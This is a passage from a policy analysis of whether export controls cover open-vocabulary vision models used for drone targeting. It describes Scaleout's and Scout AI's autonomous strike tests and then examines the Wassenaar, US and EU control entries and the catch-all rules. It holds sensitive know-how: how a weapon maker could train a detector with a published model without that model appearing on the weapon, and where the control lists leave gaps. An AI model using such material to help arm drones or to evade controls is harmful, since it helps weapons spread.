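Scaleout Systems is a Swedish company that grew out of research at Uppsala University. Its founders started it in 2018 to apply machine learning to civilian trucks and turned to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica article. NATO chose the company for an innovation programme in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025).

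In January 2026, Scaleout's software flew on a small drone from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors over a test range in Sweden. According to InternetUA's retelling of a TechRadar report, the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. People had defined the mission and set its limits beforehand, and the drone relied on a map drawn by a person, according to the headline of TechRadar's report, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). A pilot stood by throughout with a continuous connection to the aircraft, but nobody intervened between launch and strike.

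The model was small and ordinary. Downing's *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) reports that the targeting ran on "non-frontier models", unlike the large systems behind leading chatbots. Scaleout had already described its system in *From Detection to Autonomous Action*, published in February 2026. The system used a compact detector from YOLO, a widely used family of published detectors, trained to recognise three types of military vehicle. A separate part of the software scored each detection against priorities that people could adjust for the mission, and passed the highest-scoring one on for pursuit. The perception was therefore closed-set, meaning it could detect only the types of object it had been trained on. The drone "selected" targets in the sense that it ranked objects from a list people had written, using priorities people had set.

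Scaleout lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as its target types, while the press reports name an engineering vehicle. One may have stood in for another, or the accounts may describe different flights. BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the hit in its press release, which presented a three-day event with about 20 start-ups and technology companies. Scaleout emphasises that the software needs no outside connection, which may well be true, but there was one during the trial. The trial therefore shows that the software could complete a strike when nothing went wrong, but it gives little idea of what would happen if the software misidentified a target and no pilot could step in.

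Scaleout also expects users to keep changing the model. Andreas Hellander, its chief executive, described updating algorithms within a day, and 24 Канал gives the example of adapting a model trained in the desert to a city. The company plans for military units to train the model on their own footage and share only the resulting changes to it. An export licence that described the model as delivered could therefore be out of date a week later.

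### Giving a weapon its target in words

There is little public evidence of a weapon that takes a target description in words, only demonstrations by one American start-up, Scout AI, although there may be others that nobody has publicised.

Scout AI (2026) released a video in February 2026 showing a ground vehicle and several drones carrying out a mission from a commander's plain-language instruction. TechSpot reports that in the test, held in central California, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission from the command and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and drones. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, and one of them blew up an unoccupied truck without human intervention during the strike. According to *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots*, the company's examples of a command include "destroy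 the blue truck" followed by a distance and direction from an airfield.

Scout AI's software is much closer to general-purpose perception than the V2U or the Swedish drone appears to be. According to Flaherty's *Swarm control*, it uses a vision-language-action model, which turns video of the surroundings and a written instruction into actions for the machine. Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, told Wired that the company starts with the kind of large model behind civilian chatbots and retrains it for military planning and perception. The result is therefore a fine-tuned general model, rather than a published model used unchanged or a small detector trained for three vehicles.

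The filmed test is limited evidence of how well the system perceives. The instruction included the truck's location, which removed much of the need to search, and a truck parked on a test range is easier to identify than one in traffic. Scout AI chose what to film, and no outside tester has published error rates for the system. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, supports military use of such models but says it is hard to verify that they behave reliably. At the time, Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it could be deployed. The company has since won an $11 million Pentagon contract for its command software.

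Draper's munitions-clearing system already accepts written sentences describing its targets. Turning a similar system into a weapon would require engineering and legal work, but the perception component could stay much the same.

### Fielded, in development, or still to come

No public evidence shows an open-vocabulary model selecting targets in a fielded weapon. The V2U is the closest candidate, but only because outsiders cannot rule out that it uses general-purpose perception. The Ukrainian drones that CSIS studied and the Swedish demonstrator used more narrowly trained recognisers, and Scout AI's system was a demonstration.

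Secrecy explains part of this. Details of the V2U became public because the drones came down on Ukrainian territory and HUR had reasons to publicise Russia's use of foreign components. A working military system that nobody had captured might leave no public trace. Still, there are practical reasons to think the pattern is real. An army that knows which vehicles it is looking for, and has years of labelled footage of them, gains little from a model that can also find other objects. Purpose-trained detectors usually do better on a fixed list of objects, as they did in the disaster-image tests.

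Size is a weaker explanation. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, estimates in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* that systems as capable as today's frontier AI will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones. It also judges that general-purpose systems do not yet match human drone operators, because the larger ones are too slow for fast-moving tasks and have not proved reliable in changing conditions. But GovAI is assessing models that could take over much of a pilot's job, and an open-vocabulary detector does far less and is far smaller. SAM 3 is less than a tenth of the size of the models that Scout AI put on its drones. Detectors are more likely held back by their accuracy from the air and by the availability of better options for the targets armies already know.

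Those reasons would not apply to everyone. An armed group with no labelled footage, or a force facing equipment it had never photographed, would gain much more from a model that finds objects from a typed phrase, even if the results were poor. GovAI also expects militaries to field less reliable autonomous systems first where mistakes have less serious consequences, such as in non-lethal tasks or places without civilians or friendly troops.

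Armed forces may already be using open-vocabulary models to prepare training data. Since 2022 the Avengers team has developed AI models to help its analysts label footage, though it had to train those models itself. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) reports that CSIS judged AI tools "likely critical" in training the software of the drones Ukraine used in its June 2025 "Spider Web" attack inside Russia. Neither case is known to involve an open-vocabulary model, so the evidence is indirect. At least one military developer has probably tried one, since models such as SAM 3 can label training images in bulk.

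The evidence best supports the view that weapons may use open-vocabulary perception in future, and that it is probably a development tool for the people who make them. Its use in development would be harder to detect. An engineer could use a published model to label 50,000 frames of drone video, train a small detector on the result, and install only the detector. HUR's examiners could then recover every file on the weapon and find no copy of the model that labelled the frames.

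## Do the control lists cover an open-vocabulary model?

The control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the EU and the United States have no entry for open-vocabulary models, or for object detection in general, so exporters have to classify this software mainly by what its developers made it for. For example, an engineer might label drone video with a published open-vocabulary model, then train a small tank detector on the labelled frames. The lists probably cover the detector if the engineer made it for a weapon, but they almost certainly don't cover the open-vocabulary model.

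### How software gets onto a list

A government can name a kind of software and attach measurable conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in January 2025 for the trained parameters of the largest AI models, setting a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations during training. An exporter could check that number without considering the model's purpose. SAM 3 is far too small to have come near the threshold. BIS never enforced the rule that contained the entry, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

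Most software on the control lists is there because of the equipment it serves. An entry for a missile or a thermal camera is usually accompanied by one for software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use that item. On the Wassenaar lists, terms with formal definitions appear in quotation marks, and other words have their dictionary meanings. "Specially designed" appears without quotation marks, so it has no formal definition, which helps explain why member states interpret it differently. The United States wrote its own definition, which is long and quite different in structure.

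The test for technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, is narrower. The lists cover only "required" technology, which Wassenaar members define as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The alignment procedure that gives a missile seeker its accuracy probably meets this definition, while an optics textbook doesn't, even though it helps people build seekers. Required technology stays on the munitions list even if it is also useful for an unlisted civilian product.

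A file of trained parameters doesn't clearly count as either software or technology. Wassenaar members define software as a collection of programs, and a parameter file holds numbers that a program reads. They define technology as specific information, in forms such as blueprints, formulae and "models". SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann concludes that a trained model may count as either. BIS put its short-lived 2025 entry under technology. The classification determines which test applies. It also affects the publication exemption, because the Wassenaar munitions entry for technology excludes information in the public domain and the entry for software does not.

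### The munitions entries

The entry closest to target recognition in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) is ML5, on fire control, surveillance and warning equipment. It covers "target acquisition, designation, range-finding, surveillance or tracking systems" and "detection, recognition or identification equipment". Its opening words limit it to equipment "specially designed for military use", which excludes a phone with a bird-identification app, even though the words about recognition would otherwise fit one.

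ML21 covers software. ML21.a applies to software specially designed or modified for the development, production, operation or maintenance of equipment on the list. ML21.b names particular kinds of program. Some of these, such as command-and-control software, are covered only if they are specially designed for military use. Software for determining the effects of weapons has no such condition, presumably because it has few civilian uses.

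ML21.c fills a gap between the two. It covers software designed or modified so that unlisted equipment can "perform the military functions" of listed equipment. According to a note, exporters must classify an ordinary computer with such software installed under the entries for military systems. ML21.c seems to cover new software that gives a commercial drone a target-acquisition function.

ML22 covers technology required for listed items. ML17.f covers "libraries" specially designed or modified for military use with listed equipment. A library is defined as "a collection of technical information, reference to which may enhance the performance" of a system. A stored set of target descriptions and example pictures arguably meets this definition. For a system such as Draper's munitions clearer, ML17.f might therefore apply to the user's descriptions and pictures even if ML21 did not apply to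 the detector.

These quotations come from the December 2022 edition. Wassenaar members have since amended the lists, most recently in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. A British government notice, *The Export Control Amendment Regulations 2025* (2025), describes the ML21-related changes Britain adopted that year as editorial.

The US Munitions List counterpart to ML5 is Category XII, which covers fire control, laser, imaging and guidance equipment. The ITAR also cover software and technical data directly related to listed items. Where an entry uses the term "specially designed", exporters apply a two-stage test. The first stage catches an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled characteristic, or if it is a part or software for use in or with a defence article. This stage is very broad and would include even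 a screw used in a defence article.

The second stage releases software that the first one caught if it does the same job, equally well, as a product that is already in production and not on the list. It also releases software that was developed for both listed and unlisted products, or for general purposes with no particular product in mind. Developers who rely on what they intended need documents from the time of development to prove it.

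In January 2025, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) added to the list certain fluids that developers had created for critical military uses because existing fluids were unsuitable. The department limited the entry to "specially designed" fluids so that it would not cover general-purpose fluids later selected for a military application. It adopted the rule with changes that August. If the department applied the same reasoning to software, a general-purpose model would not become a munition just because an arms manufacturer chose it.

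### Classifying the published model

ML5 doesn't cover the published model, which a company trained for warehouse robots and video editors, because the model is neither equipment nor made for military use. ML21.a and ML21.c don't cover it either, because nobody designed or modified it for listed equipment.

The technology test is slightly harder to apply, since the model could do part of what a target-acquisition system does. But a model that finds trucks, bicycles and roof tiles is not *peculiarly* responsible for finding targets. An arms manufacturer could replace it with any of several other published detectors. It is also weakest at some of the tasks that distinguish military recognition from civilian recognition.

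A weapon maker's use of the model might satisfy the first stage of the US test. The release for general-purpose software should then apply, and the developer's published description of intended uses would be good evidence for that. SAM 3's description includes no specifically military uses. A published model may be outside the EAR under the publication exemption. If it is subject to the EAR, it would be classified as EAR99.

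In his analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann similarly suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development, including setting its goals, collecting data, choosing the learning method and training. Basic learning algorithms are so widely useful that they would seldom count as "required", even if the finished model were on a list. Raw data doesn't enable much either. Labelling, selecting and packaging the data takes deliberate work, so he argues that a labelled dataset reveals what its makers wanted the model to do. The variety of phrases in SAM 3's image dataset shows that Meta wanted a model for nearly everything.

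He makes an exception for methods that learn from large amounts of unlabelled data, which reveal much less about purpose. SAM 3's encoders are a partial example, since they were trained on pictures that came with captions, and nobody wrote those captions for a recognition task.

### Classifying the fine-tuned model

The second firm downloads the published file and trains it further on perhaps a few thousand pictures of military vehicles, with labels such as "self-propelled howitzer". On Brockmann's reasoning, those labels are evidence of purpose. Because ML21 includes the word "modified", changing the model for a controlled purpose is enough for the entry to apply, even though the firm didn't build it.

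The lists still need a connection to military equipment or a military function, and labels alone don't establish one. Four firms could train on the same pictures with different results:

| What the firm fine-tunes the model for | Likely result on the Wassenaar Munitions List |
|---|---|
| The seeker of a guided munition | Covered: ML21.a, software modified for listed equipment |
| A commercial drone that will pick out vehicles for attack | Probably covered: ML21.c, unlisted equipment performing a military function |
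| A military robot that finds unexploded shells | Probably covered: ML21.a, because ML4 includes military equipment for detecting and disposing of munitions |
| A news organisation that checks war footage | Probably not covered: no listed equipment and no military function |

ML4 covers equipment specially designed for military use and for handling, detecting or disposing of bombs and similar devices, so a model for clearing bombs from a runway can be on the same list as one for attacking it. The exporter has to apply for a license, which officials can approve.

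The news organisation's case is the hardest to settle, because its file might be nearly identical to the drone firm's. An official who tested both would find that each recognises howitzers. Neither file would show how to classify it, because a fine-tuned open-vocabulary model still accepts any phrase. The official would need contracts, emails, training records and the firm's account of its customers.

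The training records may be small. Ten examples per class more than doubled SAM 3's score on specialised images, so a useful dataset may contain fewer than a hundred pictures. Brockmann accepts that his approach doesn't replace the traditional assessment of an item.

There is a strong case that ML21 covers Scaleout's detector for military vehicles. Scout AI's retrained general model also seems to count as "modified" under ML21, although most of its training had nothing to do with war.

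Under the US test, fine-tuning for a weapon should also bring the model onto the list. The release for equivalent products is unlikely to help, because it requires the same performance as an unlisted product, and the developer fine-tuned the model to improve its performance. Friling Law takes a similar view in *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, arguing that a model's parameters may be controlled technical data if the model was designed, adapted or modified for a listed defence article. It adds that datasets can be too, if they encode targeting parameters or the performance of listed systems, and that helping a foreign client optimise a targeting model can need approval even if no files are transferred. These are a law firm's opinions, and the State Department may draw the lines differently.

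### Classifying the installed model

If an arms manufacturer puts a copy of the model in a munition's guidance system, exporting the munition requires a licence. ML4 covers bombs, missiles and other explosive devices specially designed for military use, whatever software they contain. The copy is part of the licensed item. ML21.a would probably also cover the fine-tuned version on its own.

The difficult case is a manufacturer that installs the published file unchanged. Friling Law argues that integrating a model into a controlled weapon may by itself make the model technical data. It doubts that anyone could treat a weapon's target-identification software as commercially separable from the weapon. The State Department's explanation of its fluids entry supports the opposite conclusion for an unmodified general-purpose product. The department's reasoning seems the safer guide because the department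 applies the test, though it was writing about fluids.

Both positions can be partly right if the system is split into its components. The manufacturer must write code that feeds the camera's pictures to the model, sets the score threshold and passes a match to the guidance system. ML21.a covers that code, and ML22 covers the information required to make the combination work. The published file itself could remain unlisted, and a company that exported only that file for use in a warehouse would not need a licence under the lists.

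This result is legally consistent but leaves a large gap. The lists cover the munition, the integration code and the fine-tuned model, and a government can control all three through the arms manufacturer if that manufacturer is in its jurisdiction. A foreign manufacturer that downloads the published file and writes its own code has not imported anything on a list.

### The US entry for finding objects in overhead images

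The United States once listed object recognition among the technologies it was considering for export controls. In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which directed the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public to help identify them. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) lists 14 broad categories. The 11 examples under artificial intelligence include "computer vision (e.g., object recognition, image understanding)". Faceprint technology appears under surveillance.

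The notice was a consultation, and none of those examples became controlled as a result of it. The Act requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. BIS also said it wanted to avoid harming American leadership in science and engineering. The eventual rule was far narrower than the general control on object recognition that the 2018 list might have led readers to expect.

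On 6 January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entry 0D521, which took effect the same day. It covered geospatial imagery software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse such imagery and point clouds automatically (BIS, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery*, 2020). Geospatial imagery means pictures tied to places on the earth, mostly from satellites and aircraft. A point cloud is a set of measured positions, such as a laser scan of a street. A convolutional network passes small learned filters across an image, and was then the standard design for image recognition.

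The software also had to meet four conditions, all of them at once. It had to:

1. provide a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to extract positive and negative samples;
2. reduce variation among the positive samples by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation to a common standard;
3. train the network on the samples to detect the chosen object;
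4. find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern with that of the positive samples.

These four conditions describe a process in which an analyst clicks on examples of a vehicle in a satellite picture, and on some things that are not that vehicle. The software rotates and recolours the examples so that they look alike, trains a network on them, and searches the rest of the imagery. BIS put the entry in a table where it can identify an item by model number or by a broader description. The conditions are so specific that BIS may have had one product in mind, though it named none.

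Exporters of software that met the description needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only licence exception was for certain exports to or by US government agencies. The law firm WSGR warned that companies might also need a licence before letting foreign employees in the United States see the source code, or before sending updates to existing foreign customers. It estimated that a licence could take three months or more, and put the civil penalty for each violation at about $305,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

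WSGR thought software missing any one of the four conditions was probably outside the entry, but separate programs that met all four when used together were probably inside it. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice to the US national laboratory's staff, said that the control applied to the software but not to the technology for developing or using it, or to products that benefited from it. On that reading, a finished tank detector trained with 0D521 software would have been outside the entry, since the detector had no interface and didn't train anything.

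### How the entry expired

BIS placed 0D521 in a temporary series it created in 2012 for items that seemed to need control but had no permanent entry yet. An item stays there for one year. BIS can grant up to two one-year extensions if the US government has proposed a multilateral control on the item. The reasoning is that a control works better if other suppliers share it.

The government submitted its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. But the Arrangement did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so its members could not consider the proposal, according to *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS extended the entry to January 2022. The members held only limited discussions in 2021 and did not have enough time for the proposal, so BIS's *Export Control Classification Number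 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the entry again, to 6 January 2023.

After three years, a further extension would have required the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to determine that it was in the national interest, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish that determination. The regulation contains no such determination. A copy of the Commerce Department's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, still gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99, and its amendment history ends with the January 2022 extension. BIS's own copy gives the same date.

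The entry is still in the table, but expired entries evidently stay there. The same table includes an epoxy for hiding electronic components from X-ray imaging, with an expiry date of November 2016. Software of the kind that 0D521 described has therefore been EAR99 since January 2023, and exporters can send it to most destinations without a licence.

Wassenaar members did not discuss the proposal properly in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine made consensus much harder. It is unclear whether the proposal would have succeeded in an ordinary year, so the episode is weak evidence about whether other governments objected to controlling such software. It does show that a temporary US control can depend on a meeting that BIS doesn't run.

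### Would the entry have covered SAM 3?

Even if 0D521 were still in force, SAM 3 would not meet its opening description. The entry covered software for training a network on geospatial imagery. SAM 3 is an already trained network for pictures of all kinds, and its image encoder is a transformer, a design that compares patches of an image with one another instead of relying on convolution. It also fails the four conditions:

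| Condition in 0D521 | SAM 3 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface for picking samples from geospatial images and point clouds | The model file has no interface. Meta's demonstration website has one, but for ordinary images and video, not point clouds | No |
| Adjusts scale, colour and rotation of the positive samples | It resizes pictures and rescales their colour values, but does not turn examples to a common orientation | No |
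| Trains a convolutional network on the samples | A phrase or an example box guides the search without changing any parameters | No |
| Finds objects by matching rotational patterns | It compares learned representations of the prompt and the image | No |

A developer could build a mapping program around SAM 3 and add an interface for satellite pictures. WSGR's point about combined programs would then matter, and the program might meet the first condition. It would still not meet the third, because the user of an open-vocabulary model doesn't need to train anything to search for a new object.

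That missing step explains why the entry would have become outdated so quickly. In 2020, software that let an analyst train a detector by clicking on examples was worth controlling because training was a significant obstacle. SAM 3 can find some objects, such as airplanes, without that training, though software of the 0D521 kind might still be better at finding ships or bridges. An entry defined by the result, finding a user's chosen object in overhead pictures, would have covered both kinds of software. BIS described the method instead, which kept most civilian products out of the entry but also left out models like SAM 3.

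### Facial recognition and SIPRI's proposals

BIS returned to recognition software in July 2024, when it proposed a list entry for facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. The proposal left out systems that check a person's identity to unlock a phone or open a door. BIS took comments until that September and does not appear to have issued a final rule.

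The proposal suggests that an entry for a widespread technology could be based on the setting and purpose of the complete system. BIS tried to use these to separate phones from surveillance networks, which can run similar matching software. This is easier for faces than for objects in general, because watching a crowd is a distinct activity that calls for distinctive products. Traffic planners, farmers, rescue teams and artillery units all search landscapes for vehicles.

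In his 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann also uses facial recognition as an example of a sensitive AI technology that states could add to the Wassenaar or EU lists. He suggests adding technical parameters to the software and technology sections of new entries, so that exporters could classify models and training data more easily. He also wants states to publish guidance on when a model counts as "specially designed or modified" and when data counts as "required". For perception models, guidance might be more useful than new entries, because whether the controls cover a fine-tuned version depends on those terms, and states could publish guidance without reaching consensus on a new entry.

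Governments do not appear to have taken up the idea of adding entries for recognition software. The chair's statement on the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2025 plenary mentions changes to controls on imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. The members also removed from the control lists certain underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant.

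The EU can now control items that the multilateral regimes have not agreed to control. It did so in November 2025, adding them in a new "500" series, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The Brussels Times reported that the September 2026 update dealt with chipmaking, advanced computing and additive manufacturing, among other things. Neither update is reported to have included an entry on recognition software.

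### Could a broader entry spare civilian software?

If a government listed "software that locates objects in overhead imagery from a text description", the entry would cover SAM 3 and probably any chatbot that can draw boxes on an aerial photograph. It would also cover tools for mapping floods, counting cattle and inspecting roofs. An EU company selling roof inspection software abroad would need at least a general licence. Brockmann's warning about serious disruption to AI development and trade applies to such an entry.

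A control list entry in one country would also have a limited effect. Grounding DINO, one of the most widely used open-vocabulary detectors, came largely from a research institute in Shenzhen. The 2018 Act would require American officials to consider such foreign development, among other factors.

Supporters of a new entry could propose limiting it to military performance, but the published evidence suggests that the threshold would be hard to set. The entry might specify software that names armoured vehicles at a given distance, with a given accuracy, on a standard set of test images, so roof inspectors would not need licences. In the test by Ranasinghe and colleagues, general-purpose chat models could already name most military vehicles at 1,000 metres, so a low threshold would cover ordinary chatbots. A much higher one might cover only purpose-built recognisers, which ML21 probably covers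 already, and better general models could later reach it.

The drafters could then exclude general-purpose models by adding the words "specially designed". This would protect civilian software, but it would also leave the published model outside the list, as it is now.

A better reply is to limit the destinations. BIS required a licence for every country but Canada when it created 0D521, but the 2018 Act requires, at a minimum, that an emerging technology need a licence only for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. A broad entry at that level would not affect sales of roof inspection software to France or Brazil. It would still add to the existing catch-all controls, because the licence requirement would depend on the destination, and officials would not have to show that the exporter knew about a military use.

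Such an entry would work for companies that sell perception software under contract, since they know which country the customer is in. It would have much less effect on a file that anyone can download, because the publication exemption would probably apply regardless of destination.

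## Can controls on the end use and the end user fill the gap?

Catch-all controls depend on who the customer is and how they intend to use the product, so they can apply to a perception model that appears on no control list. They don't require proof that a developer "specially designed" the model for a particular purpose, which suits software that can find bicycles or tanks depending on the prompt. But they work only if there is a customer for the exporter to know about, and each country's rules leave out more military buyers than one might expect.

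### From Iraq to the catch-all

The United States introduced its first catch-all controls in the early 1980s. In *"Catch All" Controls* (2000), Nilsson, then an analyst at the Commerce Department, explains that American officials realised in the 1970s that other countries could make weapons of mass destruction with ordinary, unlicensed goods. The early rules covered only nuclear end uses. Before and during the 1991 Gulf War, the US government discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

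The discovery came as Washington was shortening its control lists at the end of the Cold War. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Washington's compromise was the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Companies could sell far more without a licence, but they had to apply for one if they knew a sale would help such a weapons programme. By 2000 more than 95% of American exports were EAR99 items, the main target of the catch-alls.

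Other governments followed slowly. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, became the first multilateral regime to adopt a catch-all in 2002, according to a SIPRI yearbook chapter. The group also committed its members to controlling intangible transfers of knowledge. Wassenaar members agreed in 2003 to control unlisted dual-use items for military end uses in places under a binding UN arms embargo. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation researcher, argues that the changes after Iraq improved controls on nuclear trade but were ad hoc and too limited. Governments were giving priority to the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

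Catch-all controls therefore first covered weapons that most governments agreed nobody should help to spread. Governments later extended them to conventional arms, and the rules for those still vary a good deal between countries.

### What the exporter has to know

Under American rules, an exporter "knows" about an end use if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the exporter ignored facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The Commerce Department publishes examples of warning signs, which it calls red flags. Nilsson mentions one of them, a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer.

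Companies complained that they couldn't tell which buyers worried the government. Officials responded with the "informed" process, in which BIS tells an exporter, by letter or by publishing a customer's name, that a sale poses an unacceptable risk. Under the current rule on military end uses, BIS can also give notice orally if written notice follows within two working days. The process lets the government act on intelligence that the exporter could never have obtained.

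EU member states may extend the duty to notify the authorities to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. British law goes further for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who suspects such a use must make "all reasonable enquiries" and be satisfied that the suspicion is wrong before going ahead, according to Stewart's presentation on the British rules.

An exporter who meets the threshold has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision. In the United States, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State usually join the review. They consider whether the item suits the stated use, what it would contribute to a weapons programme and how likely the buyer is to divert it. For some countries, the rules set a presumption or a policy of denial, so the outcome is nearly settled in advance.

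### The American rules and their exceptions

The main American control on conventional military customers, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, has a large exception. An exporter who knows of a military use or user in Russia or Belarus needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR. For China, Myanmar, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the requirement covers only the items named in a supplement to the rule, which does not include EAR99 models.

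If an American company knowingly sold an EAR99 detector to a Chinese tank regiment, this rule alone would not require a licence, but other rules might. BIS can tell the company that a specific export needs a licence, whatever the item, and the munitions rules would apply if the company had adapted the model for a weapon.

The rule on military intelligence has no such exception. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item subject to the EAR, for China as well as Russia, Iran and several other countries. A military-intelligence end user is any "intelligence or reconnaissance organization" of the armed services or national guard. Such organisations look for vehicles in overhead pictures, so the most obvious military customer for an open-vocabulary model falls under the stricter rule. It is less clear whether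 a tank regiment's own scouts count as a reconnaissance organisation.

A separate section of Part 744 of the EAR, the part on end users and end uses, covers missiles and drones. An exporter needs a licence for any item that it knows a buyer will use to design, develop, produce or use unmanned aircraft with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a group of countries that includes China. It also needs a licence if it can't determine the range. The rule was written to restrict the delivery of weapons of mass destruction, so small strike drones like those common in Ukraine usually fall below its range threshold.

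American law also bars citizens, residents and companies of the United States ("US persons") from knowingly supporting certain foreign programmes without a licence, even if no American product is involved. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, these programmes include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services, as BIS noted when it tightened the rules in 2021. They do not include ordinary armed forces, although the ITAR separately control help with weapons on their own list.

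Finally, the Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified items, often everything subject to the EAR. An exporter can check a name against the list without judging anyone's intentions, but a listed company may have unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed entities. Holdings are added together (BIS, 2025), so the rule would cover a drone maker owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed firm is therefore not restricted simply because of who owns it.

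### Europe, Japan and China

| Rule | Unlisted items or help it covers | Customers or destinations | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military end use | Any item for Russia and Belarus; items in a supplement for the other five countries | Military uses and users in seven countries | Knowledge, or notice from BIS (for any item) |
| US military intelligence | Any item subject to the EAR | Military intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of China, Russia, Iran and others | Knowledge or notice |
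| US missiles and drones | Any item subject to the EAR | Mainly long-range systems in a group of countries that includes China | Knowledge or notice |
| US persons | Help of almost any kind, with or without a US item | Weapons of mass destruction, missiles, military intelligence | Knowledge or notice |
| US Entity List | The items each listing specifies | Named organisations | A listed party to the transaction |
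| EU Article 4 | Any dual-use item | Weapons of mass destruction anywhere; military end uses under an arms embargo | Awareness or notice; suspicion in some states |
| EU Article 5 | Cyber-surveillance items | Internal repression, serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | Awareness or notice; suspicion in some states |
| Japan, since October 2025 | A specified group of sensitive goods and related technology, with notices for other items | Conventional weapons, including in countries under no embargo | Knowledge of the use or user, or notice |
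| China, since December 2024 | Any unlisted dual-use item | Weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, risks to Chinese national security and interests | Knowledge, constructive knowledge or notice |

Article 4 of the EU regulation covers every dual-use item, unlike the American rule for China. For conventional arms, though, it applies only where there is an arms embargo. Its definition of a military end use covers little more than building the item into a military product or using "production, test or analytical equipment" to develop or make one. An army that runs a published detector over archived reconnaissance pictures does neither. A weapons company that uses the detector to label training images comes closer, though the word "equipment" fits a file of numbers poorly. The American definition covers anything that "supports or contributes to" the development of military items, so it includes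 labelling much more clearly.

China is a difficult case under Article 4. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision of the EU's Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, so it is arguable that Article 4 doesn't cover Chinese military customers.

Article 5 deals with surveillance and human rights and doesn't require an embargo, but it is too narrow to cover general perception models. It applies to cyber-surveillance items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people by monitoring or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. This is the same intent test that keeps the published model off the control lists. Software that searches a city's hacked camera feeds for one person might qualify, but a general detector does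 not, even if a police force uses it to pick out protesters with red umbrellas, because nobody designed it for covert surveillance.

Japan used to control unlisted items for conventional weapons largely through government notices, unless the destination was under a UN arms embargo. Since October 2025, exporters of a specified group of sensitive goods have had to do their own checks on the use and the user for most other countries as well. Japan's trade ministry can also now send notices about exports to trusted partners, in case the goods are sent on to another country. Because the new duty depends on a list of goods, it resembles the American supplement more than the EU's Article 4.

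China's 2024 regulations on dual-use items, which implement its 2020 Export Control Law, have the broadest wording. An exporter needs permission for an unlisted item if it knows or should know that the item may endanger national security and interests. The Ministry of Commerce could decide that a perception model going to almost any foreign army meets that test.

China also has a list of foreign organisations. In June 2026 the ministry added ten American companies, including Red Cat Holdings and its subsidiary Teal Drones. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the order also forbids people and institutions worldwide to pass Chinese-made dual-use goods to them. Grounding DINO came largely from Shenzhen, so in principle China's law matters as much as the American one for open-vocabulary models.

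### Three ways of supplying one model

Suppose three American companies supply the model, which its developer trained for warehouse robots and video editors. One fine-tunes it for named customers, another lets customers use it over the internet, and the third posts the model file for anyone to download.

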